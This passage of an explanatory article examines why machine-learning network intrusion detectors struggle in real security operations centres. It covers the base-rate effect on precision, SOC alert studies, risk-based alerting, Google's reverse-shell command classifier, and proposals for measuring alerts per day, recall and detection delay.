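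Anomaly detectors need only benign traffic for training, which makes them much easier to retrain. Zaro trained two on benign flows from the corrected CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on the same network. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign flows, one found 10.5% of the attacks on average and the other 4.6%. Benign traffic also changes over time. In the time-ordered test, supervised detectors with the same 1% target flagged 1.4% to 1.6% of the later benign flows, even though all the traffic came from a single week on one testbed.

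Retraining on local data cannot make up for a narrow set of training attacks either. Campos held out campaigns but kept the same network, so the detectors had local training data, yet they still missed many attacks in the two original CIC datasets. The 0.949 on the corrected data is more encouraging for local retraining, provided that new campaigns resemble old ones as closely as they do in that recording.

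Catillo and colleagues note that training and tuning a complex neural network for one dataset can take weeks or months of trial and error. They want researchers to report how long their method takes to adapt to a different dataset. Anyone who defends a detector by saying that users will retrain it should be able to state that time and the number of labelled local attacks the detector needs.

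## From a test score to alerts that analysts can use

A detector can be free of shortcuts, trained on local traffic and tested on held-out campaigns, and still be useless to the people who check its alerts. Attacks make up a large share of most test sets but a tiny share of the traffic on a real network. A false-positive rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore produce far more false alerts than true ones once the detector is deployed.

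### Ten thousand false alerts a day

An invented network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A detector with a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 would raise these alerts:

true alerts = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alerts = 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999

Only 990 of the 10,989 alerts are for real attacks, so precision is 9%. If each alert took ten minutes to check, one day's alerts would keep about 230 analysts busy for an eight-hour shift. On a test set in which 20% of flows are attacks, the same detector has a precision of 99.6%.

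The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of all traffic that is malicious. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. A randomly chosen flow is malicious and raises an alert with probability br. It is harmless and raises an alert with probability (1 − b)f. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alert is real is the first of these divided by their sum:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

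For half of the alerts to be real, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal. On this network, b is 0.0001, so

f = br / (1 − b) = 0.0001 × 0.99 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001

For half of its alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless flows, a tenth of the current rate. For nine in ten to be real, the limit would be about 1 in 91,000. Better recall would hardly help, since at the current false-positive rate, even a detector that caught every malicious flow would have a precision of only 9.1%.

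This means that the F1 score on a benchmark can favour the wrong detector:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| False-positive rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| F1, test set with 20% attacks | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| False alerts a day on the network | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Precision on the network | 9.0% | 49.5% |

B has the lower F1, but it raises a tenth of the false alerts and misses only ten more malicious flows a day.

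Rates this low are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 independent harmless flows with no false alerts, and near-copies are not independent. Catillo and colleagues give an example of how a test set made up mostly of attacks can hide a high false-positive rate. A detector is tested on 10,000 attack records and 100 harmless ones, and it flags half of the harmless ones. Its precision and recall are both about 0.99, but it would raise five million false alerts a day on the network above. Catillo and colleagues want every study to report the false-positive rate.

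Stefan Axelsson made the classic version of this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, only 66% of its alarms would be correct. With a recall of 0.7, the figure would be 58%. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. The published anomaly detectors he compared had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature-based system in the DARPA evaluation came close to the required rate, though on simulated traffic.

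The target depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson assumed that operators would accept at most half of all alarms being false, but knew of no experiments on this in computer security. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm well before that point.

### What analysts receive

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. SOCs rarely share their data, but Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 115 million alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The alerts came from hand-written rules and Zeek, a widely used network monitoring tool. The nine-member SOC received an average of about 135,000 of these alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and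 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022.

In the second period, an automatic system handled 45% of the alerts, for example by blocking the sender. That still left almost 14,000 a day. The researchers worked with the SOC's analysts to sort all the alerts from this period by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts | Number of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 48.9% | 7.06 million |
| Failed attacks | 27.4% | 3.95 million |
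| Unknown | 23.7% | 3.42 million |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | 1,114 |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has an acceptable explanation. Outside security firms caused 2.7 million of them while testing the centre's defences at its request. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022) and also found that most of the alerts practitioners call false positives are benign triggers.

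The 0.01% mostly reflects one attack, in which an intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other networks. That attack caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, while the other two successful attacks in that period caused 12 and one. If the first attack had caused only a few alerts, the share would have been even closer to zero, although the SOC would have had just as many attacks to find.

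The SOC's network alerts also did not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 that investigators knew of. Account owners noticed two of the four, and other people or tools found the other two. In all four cases the attacker had used a compromised account. Such a login can look like any other, so reducing false alerts would not have helped to detect these attacks.

This SOC protects a research network that accepts connections from all over the world, so its numbers may not apply to a company behind a strict firewall. Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied a commercial SOC that monitors its customers' networks with Suricata. Over 390 days at two customers, a large educational institution and an IT company, Suricata's rules raised about 30 million alerts and the SOC reported 42 incidents, or roughly 700,000 alerts per incident. The analysts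 did not have to deal with all of these alerts, because the count includes those from rules that the SOC had switched off for being too noisy. The SOC also counts an attack as an incident only if at least one step succeeded.

Vendors' figures need more caution. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* reports an average of 3,832 alerts a day per SOC, from a survey by Vectra AI, which sells detection products. A single tool at the supercomputing centre raised more than six times as many, so such averages must depend heavily on what people count as an alert.

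### Sorting the alerts

Many SOCs respond by ranking alerts instead of trying to eliminate the false ones. In risk-based alerting, an alert counts for more if its rule is rated severe or rarely fires, or if the same machine has set off several different rules within a short time. The method needs no training data. SOCs that adopted it have reported large gains, such as a rise in the share of alerts that were real from 7% to 33%, but this evidence is anecdotal.

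Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first systematic test of risk-based alerting in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They used eight sets of alerts from one company and four testbeds. Their best combination had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity alone.

An AUC of 0.92 means that, on average, 8% of the false alerts rank above a real one. At the company, one tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week. If nearly all were false and the average AUC applied, an analyst working down the list would read about 1,200 false alerts before reaching a typical real one, instead of 4,200 with the severity ranking. If an attack caused several alerts, the analyst would reach the first one sooner. The method may also score better on the testbeds than it would in practice, because it gives extra weight to bursts and staged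 attacks often come in dense bursts.

### Learned detectors in operation

Few SOCs seem to rely on machine learning. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only 10% of the participating SOCs used machine-learning tools for monitoring, and a survey in which such tools were a leading source of dissatisfaction. According to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), earlier studies of practitioners attribute the low uptake to unreliable alarms and to models that nobody can test well enough for high-security settings. Willinger and colleagues blame black-box models, which operators would have to trust blindly. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not survey operators to reach it.

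Researchers have also paid little attention to the analyst's workload. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 systems for analysing attacks automatically and found that only one took analysts' time into account. It also cites a study that rebuilt three published detectors and measured how many alerts they raised per computer per day. Only one detector raised few enough alerts for practical use, but it flagged the entire record of activity as malicious, so an analyst would still have had to search that record for the attack.

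Published trials of learned flow detectors on live traffic appear to be rare, and the campus test of nPrintML went badly. Momeni and colleagues at Google describe the best-documented success, a system that examines commands, rather than network flows, on tens of thousands of machines. One of its targets is the reverse shell, in which a compromised machine connects to the attacker and gives them control of its command line.

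The system has two stages. A loose rule first picks out any command that mentions, for example, both a network connection and a shell. This also catches harmless commands, such as a test of whether a port is open. Engineers could tighten the rule by requiring ">&", which would remove one such false alarm but miss some real reverse shells. Instead, they leave it loose and let a learned classifier sort the results. They first train the classifier on examples written by a language model, and set its threshold according to how many cases they can investigate each day. The analysts' verdicts then become new training data.

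On busy days, the system reduces about 250 billion events to a handful of cases. If there were five cases and all were false, the rate would be one false case per 50 billion events, far below the limit that Axelsson thought might be unattainable. This comparison favours the system, because most of those events have nothing to do with shells and are easy to discard. Still, it shows that a learned detector can keep false alerts manageable at very large scale. Momeni and colleagues also report that precision generally improved as the classifier learned from the verdicts.

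It is harder to establish how many attacks such a system misses. Fixing the number of cases per day guarantees a manageable workload, regardless of recall. Analysts only give verdicts on events that pass both stages, so their feedback can correct false alarms but not missed attacks. This account also comes from the system's developers, though it describes the system in operation rather than a benchmark score.

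### Four reasons to expect difficulty

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why machine learning was rare in working intrusion detectors when it was already successful in spam filters and product recommendations. They argued that intrusion detection is a harder kind of problem.

One premise is that errors in intrusion detection are unusually harmful. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, while a false alert takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do great damage. The alert counts from both SOCs support this. However, the harm from a false alert varies. When the supercomputing centre blocks a sender automatically, nobody has to read the alert, but a mistake could cut off a legitimate user.

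They also argued that network traffic varies so much, even within one organisation, that normal traffic is hard to define. Detectors' poor results on unfamiliar networks fit this argument. So do the supercomputing centre's alert counts, which rose sharply when a new version of Mirai appeared in 2018 and again in early 2022, when attackers and testers were looking for a newly discovered flaw. Google's system suggests that analysts can manage this variation if they keep supplying fresh labels, but few organisations could do so on the same scale.

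The next premise is that an anomaly is not necessarily an attack. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to treat everything else as suspect. The benign triggers are strong evidence that suspicious events are often harmless. Hand-written rules raised all of those alerts, so the problem isn't specific to machine learning. However, Yang and colleagues found that all three successful attacks in the later period stood out by their rare combinations of alerts. Three attacks are too few to rely on, and the researchers chose to highlight the measures that separated the attacks best.

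Finally, an analyst has to know what an alert means. Sommer and Paxson called the distance between a detector's output and its practical meaning the "semantic gap", and El Mahdaouy and colleagues still cite it as a basic limit on detectors that judge single flows. An analyst can't tell from an anomaly score of 0.97 which machine to disconnect. The evidence for this premise is weaker and consists mostly of practitioners' opinions and cases like the detector that flagged everything. Testing it would require giving analysts the same alerts with and without explanations and comparing their decisions. Google's system largely avoids the problem because an analyst can read the suspicious command.

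Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to pick a narrow target and to find out why a detector works. They did not conclude that machine learning was useless for this task. A classifier for reverse shells follows the first part of their advice, because its target is very narrow.

### Alerts per day and attacks found

A SOC considering a detector needs to know how many alerts it would raise each day on ordinary traffic when set to catch a given share of attacks. Researchers can count the alerts by running the detector on a real network. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many attacks went undetected. One solution is to stage attacks on the same network, like those in Uetz and colleagues' company data, and count how many the detector finds. The staged attacks must not stand out for accidental reasons, such as coming from a machine with unusual settings. There must also be enough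 of them, because a detector that catches only 70% of attacks would still find ten out of ten about one time in 35.

The result also depends on what counts as an attack. A detector that flags failed scans will have high precision if the scans count as attacks and low precision if only successful break-ins do, but the analysts' workload is the same either way. Yang and colleagues therefore ask dataset creators to label successful attacks, failed attacks and benign triggers separately. The "Attempted" label in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 partly does this. Yang and colleagues also recommend testing with attacks making up as little as 0.01% of alerts. Successful attacks would be an even smaller share of the input to a detector that examines all traffic.

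Analysts investigate incidents rather than individual flows. Suppose that, on the invented network, the 990 true alerts come from five attacks and the 9,999 false ones come from 60 harmless programs. Grouping the alerts by cause leaves 65 incidents to check. Precision falls from 9% to 7.7%, but the workload falls by more than 99%. If the false alerts instead came from 3,000 different programs, the scores for individual flows would be the same, but only 5 of the 3,005 incidents would be attacks.

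Recall needs to be reported for each type of attack. Catillo and colleagues compare two detectors that each find 9,900 of 10,000 attack records, but one finds all three types of attack and the other finds only the most common type.

Grouping can discard information that investigators need later. At the supercomputing centre, Zeek combined repeated scans into one alert and left out the addresses of the scanned machines. Only 52% of the alerts identified a victim. The researchers recovered many of the missing addresses from connection logs, which the SOC keeps for only two years.

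### Speed, cost and age

The attack on the database server shows why time to detection should be split into the time from intrusion to alert and the time from alert to response. The intruder got in at 03:42, and the first alert came at 03:44, when the server began scanning other machines. An analyst cut the server off at 07:11. A faster detector could have saved two minutes at most, while someone available to act on the alert at night could have saved more than three hours.

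Some detectors add their own delays. A detector that needs complete flow records can't judge a connection until it ends or the flow tool cuts it off, which can take up to two minutes with CICFlowMeter. El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that neural networks that read a sequence of flows in both directions need later flows to judge earlier ones. These networks are therefore suitable only for analysis after the event, unless they process the traffic in short chunks.

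Ten million flows a day is an average of 116 a second. A detector that handles one flow at a time has less than 9 milliseconds for each, and much less at busy times. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, compare every flow in a sequence with every other, so doubling the sequence length quadruples the number of comparisons. At Google, simple models that count short fragments of text classified commands as well as more complex models did. A study that recommends a computationally demanding model should therefore report its processing time next to that of a less demanding one.

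A single test also can't show how long a detector stays useful. Researchers could freeze the detector after training and report its recall and number of alerts per day for each of the following months, then repeat the test with regular retraining and report how many new labels the retraining needed. Signature rules need upkeep too. The commercial SOC updates its rules daily, and Teuwen and colleagues found that both recently added rules and very old ones mattered for detecting incidents.

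### Comparing with signature rules

Since most SOCs already have signature rules, a learned detector has to add something to them. A comparison with Suricata is fair only if someone has tuned its rules, because switching on every available rule would make it look much noisier than it is in a well-run SOC. At the commercial SOC, a small number of rules caused most of the alerts, and most rules never fired. Rules caused more unnecessary work if they did not limit repeated alerts, did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, or used broader patterns meant to catch more variants of an attack.

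The attacks for such a comparison have to come from incident reports or be staged, because labels taken from Suricata, as in the campus test, would count any attack it missed as harmless. Researchers can then limit both systems to the same number of incidents per day and count the attacks that only the learned detector finds and those that only the rules find.
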